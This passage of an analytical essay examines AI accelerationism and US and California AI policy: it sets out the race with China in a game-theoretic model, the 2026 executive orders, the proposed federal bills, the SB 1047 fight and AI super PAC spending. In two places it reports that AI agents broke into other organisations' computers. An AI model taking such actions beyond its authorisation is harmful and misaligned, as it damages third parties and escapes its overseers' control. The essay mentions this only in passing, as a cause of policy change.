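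Trump, Kratsios and their colleagues wrote about "human flourishing", but they expected it to follow from American dominance and promised it mainly to Americans. Vance came closer to Andreessen's argument when he listed what AI might do for health care, jobs and free expression. But he spoke of losing an industry and opportunities, and did not suggest that the technology would never exist if Europe kept its rules. British ministers worried about growth and depending on other countries' AI.

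Hardly anyone in these documents said that delay kills people either, although Andreessen had made that charge famous and the administration knew him well. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (2026), Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, suggests that accelerationists realised "delay is murder" is "a political loser" and now talk about China instead.

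That may be part of it, but officials also have a simpler reason. Voters elect them to look after one country, for a few years at a time. A minister who justified a data centre by the number of people who might live around other stars, rather than by jobs, would sound very odd. Officials also need a reason that people with different ideas about the far future can accept. Cremer and Kemp object that most people don't share the values behind the fear of curtailed potential, but that objection doesn't apply to an argument about national income.

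The policy documents show only that governments think caution is expensive and might benefit a rival. They contain no claim about humanity, which weakens the accelerationist case in one respect, because people sometimes cite these policies as a sign that governments now accept that caution is the greater existential risk.

### Why the race needs no claim about humanity

The race with China is the strongest of the official reasons. Trump's advisers could use it without deciding whether a future without AI would be a catastrophe, because they assumed that someone would build it. They also did not need to argue that a pause would be permanent, because even a short delay can matter in a race and America's lead in models is only months.

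The four-number test from the first section can be adapted to an official who cares who wins. Let v be the value of a future in which China gets there first, compared with 1 for a future in which America does. Suppose America has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and an 80% chance of winning if it goes ahead, and that slowing down alone cuts the first figure to 8% and the second to 60%. Then

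- going ahead is worth 0.90 × (0.8 + 0.2v);
- slowing alone is worth 0.92 × (0.6 + 0.4v).

If v is 0.2, these come to about 76% and 63%, so going ahead is much better. The two are equal when v is about 0.89. An official who thinks a Chinese victory would ruin the future can therefore admit that AI is dangerous and that slowing down would make it safer, and still refuse to slow down.

The answer then depends on v, which might be very low for an American official who counts only American power but should be much higher for someone who cares about humanity as a whole, because medicines discovered in China would help people everywhere. The exception is a victory that allowed the Chinese Communist Party to rule the world permanently, a tyranny of the kind Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. Only that possibility could make the race argument a claim about humanity's future. The Action Plan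 argues that the winner will set technical standards and gain economic and military benefits, not that losing could lead to permanent tyranny.

The plan also compares AI to the space race, which America won, but neither the early Soviet lead nor the American win decided very much. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person into space in 1961, yet America still reached the Moon first. Afterwards Russia kept a space programme and China built one. AI could be different if it speeds up its own development, since a small lead might then grow into a large one. But people who believe in this kind of recursive self-improvement usually think AI is very dangerous too.

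### How a race raises the risk

The usual reply to the race argument is that racing makes AI more dangerous for everyone, including the winner. A country that expects to lose its lead in six months has less time to test a system before using it. If its rival hurries too, the lead stays the same size and both have taken more risk.

The previous calculation left out China's response. The table includes it, again with invented figures. A catastrophe has a 6% chance if both countries slow down, 10% if only one races and 14% if both do. America comes first 70% of the time when both behave alike, 85% when only America races and 55% when only China does. Each entry shows the share of the future's value that America expects to keep.

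| What the two countries do | If a Chinese win is worth 20% | If a Chinese win is worth 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 71% | 91% |
| Only America races | 79% | 89% |
| Only China races | 58% | 86% |
| Both race | 65% | 83% |

In the middle column, America does better by racing, whatever China does. If China feels the same way about an American win, both will race and end up at 65%, though both would prefer the 71% they could have had by slowing down together. In the right-hand column, America does better by slowing down even if China races. The technology is the same in both columns, which differ only in how much America minds losing. In a 2013 model, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman similarly found that teams skimp more on safety the more they dislike a rival's success. Officials who describe the race as a struggle for dominance can therefore add to the danger they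 describe.

A supporter of racing can answer that America cannot check whether China has slowed down, so the top row is not available. This is a serious objection, and it is why most slowdown proposals depend on inspecting data centres. The objection would be weaker if China had its own reasons for caution. Hyams notes that the head of China's Ministry of State Security argued in September 2026 that AI threatens party rule, and that China has had some of the tightest controls on AI since 2021. But many of those controls cover deepfakes, children and what chatbots may say, and a government can enforce such rules strictly while still racing to build the most powerful systems.

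Hyams also doubts that the race is close. He cites an estimate that Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and, like Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, expects that China would probably slow if America did. His strongest point is that the administration warns of defeat by China but allowed Nvidia to resume selling AI chips there, which is inconsistent with treating the race as existential. Hyams is not neutral, since he sits on the board of a political fund that campaigns for AI rules, but the chip sales are a matter of record.

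His historical comparison is less convincing. He says that when the Soviet Union got the atomic bomb, America responded by leading a great international collaboration. America did help to build one, but it also raced, going from fewer than two hundred warheads in 1949 to more than thirty thousand by the late 1960s. The main treaties came only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which nearly ended in war, pushed the two countries to cooperate seriously.

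The Cold War shows how easily a government can misjudge a race. John F. Kennedy warned during the 1960 election that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful and that America was ahead, but America was already building hundreds more.

### Oversight returns in 2026

The administration's position began to shift in 2026, after Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, that it considered too dangerous to release to the public. In late May Trump was about to sign an order on testing such models, and executives had already been invited to the Oval Office. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that Trump cancelled the ceremony after overnight objections from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who reportedly dismissed the order as something "doomers wanted". Trump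 said he did not want a "blocker" getting in the way of America's lead over China.

Trump signed a weaker version of the order on 2 June. Companies could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release, down from 90 in the earlier draft. The National Security Agency would run secret tests of the models' hacking ability. Trump ruled out compulsory licences. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, still called the order a fundamental change from a hands-off approach, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described it as the administration's first direct involvement in testing such models before release. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute complained of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and expected officials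 to use the order to gain control over more of AI.

Events have partly proved Thierer right. On 29 September the White House announced an order on superintelligence and an agreement with the industry. Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Days later Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By early December the force had given the leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's approach as, in effect, approving models before release.

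The people who did this had spent eighteen months trying to remove such controls. They changed course after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, so they seem to have been responding to evidence. Verdon could still point to it as an example of a government that keeps asking for a little more control.

Congress moved more slowly. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill that would have overridden some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have required independent audits and reports of serious incidents, and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced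 AI*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

By 4 December there were three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Even Trahan's revised bill had dropped the idea of overriding those laws, a year after Trump's order against them.

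| Proposal | Who tests the models | What a developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meet federal safety standards and accept liability for harm to others that a model causes unintentionally |

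The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. CAISI could require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other resources go into them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, a power that Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. An accelerationist might see this as Barnett's third route to an indefinite pause, since AI would stay legal while an agency decided how fast it could improve. The draft is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

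Most of its measures would take eighteen months to start, though the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost at once. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump could veto whatever they pass. As of 4 December 2026, none of the three proposals was law.

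## Industry campaigns against AI laws

Two years before Congress received those proposals, California nearly adopted a law with similar aims, and much of the technology industry fought it. Opponents predicted that Senate Bill 1047 would drive start-ups out of the state, crush open-source AI and weaken America against China. These predictions are easier to check than claims about the far future because they concern particular companies over a few years.

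### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. After early amendments, it covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost at least $100 million. At the time, no publicly released model had passed the first threshold. Developers of covered models would have had to write a safety plan, test each model before release for its ability to cause a catastrophe, hire an outside auditor, and keep the ability to shut down any copies they controlled. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who neglected these duties.

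The bill did not cap the size of models or require a licence to build one. Wiener (2024) replied to two of its main opponents in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, calling it a "light touch approach" and pointing out that the large labs had already publicly promised to do the testing it required. If the labs kept that promise, the law would have added little to their work or to safety. Wiener thought some might break the promise as their leaders changed and competition grew.

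### What the opponents predicted

Andreessen Horowitz made the most dramatic predictions. Its partner Midha (2024) said in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that "most startups will simply have to relocate" and that legal risk would leave American open-source research "completely crushed". That August, the firm wrote to Wiener that the bill would weaken America's lead just as Chinese companies were catching up (a16z, 2024).

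Others joined in:

- Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, organised a letter of protest. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* counted more than 140 companies among the signatories. Y Combinator said developers could go to jail simply for failing to foresee how people might misuse their software.
- Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up had a16z among its investors, argued that the bill would do most harm to universities and small companies, because people would hesitate to build on open models that someone might shut down.
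- OpenAI said it would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", according to the law firm Linklaters. Google and Meta also opposed it.

These judgements were partly based on one another. *Lies and deception*, an article criticising the campaign, describes how the congresswoman Nancy Pelosi cited Li and several members of Congress when she came out against the bill. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the same members, and added few arguments of its own.

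The prediction about start-ups was weak. a16z said that early-stage AI companies routinely spend more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was that several had raised that much, not that they had spent it on one model. Midha thought cheaper computing and better algorithms would soon bring many small developers under the bill. Its $100 million spending threshold makes that unlikely. Barnett estimated that 10²⁶ calculations cost about $100 million in 2023, and each time the price halves, a developer can use twice as many before reaching the threshold. Better algorithms would let a dangerous model stay under the threshold, which suggests the bill would cover too little.

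The claim that companies would leave California was also weak. a16z objected that the bill would apply to developers with no connection to the state, but also that developers could avoid it by leaving. Both could be true only if a court stopped California from enforcing the law outside its borders. Wiener said the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, as the state's privacy law does, and few AI companies would give up customers there.

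The objection about open-source AI was much stronger. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards. A company that might be sued over what strangers did with its model could sensibly decide never to publish it. The think tank R Street called the bill "a gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. Wiener had already clarified that a developer need not be able to shut down copies that had left its possession, but it could still be sued. Supporters could answer that nobody should publish a model able to help someone kill thousands of people. The two sides disagreed about how likely such models were.

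House Science Committee Democrats raised a different problem, telling California's legislators that the standards and tests a developer would need to comply were "significantly underdeveloped". The Democrats did not have investments to protect as a16z did, although their senior member represented part of Silicon Valley.

The campaign also improved the bill. Y Combinator was wrong about jail, because perjury means knowingly lying under oath, but a16z fairly objected that executives would have to swear to guesses about rare disasters. In August, legislators removed the perjury provision and clarified that someone who modified another company's model would become responsible for it only after spending $10 million on the changes. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

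### Why Newsom vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying the same strict standards to a large model's most basic functions as to its use in risky settings.

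Newsom's first reason was his worry that the law would miss small developers, whereas a16z feared that it would reach them. A law that met his objection would have burdened more start-ups. He shared the firm's concern for innovation and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

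Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied that its safeguards mostly consisted of having a safety policy, publishing it and following it. A year later Newsom signed a law centered on that idea.

### The weaker laws that passed

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. That December, days after Trump's order against state AI laws, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act with changes that brought it close to SB 53.

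| Law | Whom it mainly covers | Main duties | Largest fines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developers of models that pass both thresholds | Safety plan, testing, outside audit, ability to shut down | 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, then 30% | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety plan and a report on each new model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
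| RAISE Act | Similar companies | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |

There is little sign that AI work has left California because of SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco, and nine months after the law took effect, AI was advancing fast enough that Amodei wanted a slowdown. New York's law has not taken effect yet, so any companies it has driven away so far would have left in anticipation.

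This is weak evidence about stricter rules. The largest fine under SB 53 is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that faces all its duties, and the law mostly requires companies to publish what the leading labs already published. Companies that stay under a law this light might still leave under a stricter one. We also can't observe what California would look like without the law, and a boom in AI spending could easily hide a small loss of companies or jobs.

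The predictions about SB 1047 were never tested because the bill never took effect. Opponents can say the veto prevented the harm, while supporters can say that companies predicted ruin from a bill only moderately stricter than a law they now obey. Both are guesses, though the $100 million threshold suggests that at least the warnings to start-ups were exaggerated.

Europe offers a somewhat better test of how companies respond to strict rules. a16z pointed out that Apple and Meta were withholding AI products there, mainly because of competition and privacy rules. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after their American release, and Meta's assistant also arrived that spring. But the licence for Meta's Llama 4 models, published in April 2025, excluded companies based in the EU. Some Europeans therefore got AI products late and others could not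 use Llama 4, which is a real drawback but much less serious than losing access to AI.

Midha's warning that California would set a precedent has proved more accurate. New York followed, and members of Congress have now proposed letting a federal agency block dangerous models. Accelerationists can fairly say that weak laws lead to stronger ones, although the first law to pass here was weaker than the bill before it, and Washington seems to have changed its position because of the attacks by AI agents.

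### A ten-year bar on state laws

Opponents of state AI laws had meanwhile tried to block most of them at once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214, with a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Supporters repeated the arguments about fifty different sets of state rules and competition with China.

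Many Republicans disliked it too. Several governors objected to losing their powers, and Senator Marsha Blackburn worried about its effect on a Tennessee law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Senator Ted Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions, but she soon abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. The vote overstates the opposition, since Cruz and others who had wanted the bar voted to remove it once they saw it would fail.

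The bar would have ended after ten years, but no federal law would have replaced the state laws in the meantime. Ten years is a long time in AI, and if superintelligence arrived within that period, as some people think it could, state rules would have come too late. Congress had not passed a general AI law by December 2026, though supporters of the bar could say that it was free to do so at any time.

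### Leading the Future and its opponents

In December 2024 the a16z partner Martin Casado claimed to be tired of venture capitalists leading the conversation about regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*). Eight months later his firm helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a type of political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Its founders modelled it on Fairshake, a super PAC that had helped defeat politicians sceptical of cryptocurrency.

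Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. At its launch, Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, said that without the right policies "we risk ceding the future of AI", along with America's economic strength and security (Fortune, 2025). He warned of losing to a rival and did not suggest that nobody would build AI.

Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. By April 2026 the group said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed's tracker shows $80.8 million in the network's official filings. The difference may include pledges and money held by an allied non-profit, Build American AI, which does not have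 to name its donors.

Opponents of the industry's campaigns also had rich backers. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, is a network of three super PACs tied to a non-profit, Public First Action. The non-profit said in June 2026 that it had raised over $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million, and Amodei personally gave $1 million to one of the super PACs. Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections. That condition may make little difference, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees the rest of its money for campaigning.

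Guardrails Alliance is smaller and distrusts both networks' billionaires. Founded by Democratic organisers, it launched in June 2026 with $5 million from technology workers and unions (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). It campaigns for workers' rights as well as AI safety. Hyams sits on its board.

### What the money bought

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses another count, $72.3 million, in which groups that want more safety rules or oppose the industry's power outspent the industry's side, $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

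The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in the June Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future defeated an opponent without electing an ally, but his defeat may still deter other legislators from writing AI laws.

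AI super PACs lost the close November race on which they spent the most. Two linked groups spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, also reports that voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures the same day.

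These win rates are less informative than they look. White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake could boast of winning about 92% of its races because its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites. They won only 10 of the 18 competitive races. All five candidates that Guardrails Alliance opposed lost, but a group can choose opponents who were likely to lose anyway. It was also a good year for Democrats, who won control of Congress, and most Republicans in close races lost regardless of which AI network supported them.

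Voters seem to have objected mainly to data centres and the threat to jobs. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Accelerationists have good reason to worry about this opposition, though it isn't evidence about whether a pause would harm humanity's future. Bostrom thinks a pause is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a mass movement that stigmatises AI. Leading the Future may have helped to build such a movement by funding a candidate whose opponent could then campaign against her donors.

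### What a financial motive proves

Hyams argues that the most vocal supporters of speeding up AI have direct financial ties to its growth. This is true of a16z, which told Wiener that its funds held stakes in nearly a hundred AI companies. Investors gain if their companies face no rules, at least until an accident turns the public against them.

Large labs can gain from rules too. Midha called SB 1047 "blatant regulatory capture" because big companies have large legal teams and small ones do not. Such capture is possible in principle, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought the bill, which suggests they did not expect to profit from it. The charge fits Anthropic somewhat better. It endorsed SB 53, and a law that requires companies to publish a safety plan adds little work for a company that already has one, while forcing less careful rivals to catch up. But SB 53 exempts companies with less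 than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties, so it does little to keep newcomers out.

A motive makes a statement less informative, but it doesn't make the statement false. Suppose you think a law has a 10% chance of being ruinous. An investor who stands to lose money might call it ruinous 95% of the time if it is and 80% of the time if it isn't, so the warning should raise your estimate only to about 12%. Someone with nothing at stake might give the same warning 70% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false, so it should raise your estimate to about 44%. Neither warning should lower it. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that a law must be good because a16z opposes it, or that a danger must be invented because Anthropic talks about it.

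The House Democrats' doubts about safety standards therefore deserve more weight than Midha's forecast of an exodus. So does Newsom's concession that the danger was real, because he made it while rejecting the bill. Claims that anyone can check, such as the number of start-ups that had spent $100 million training a single model, deserve even more weight.
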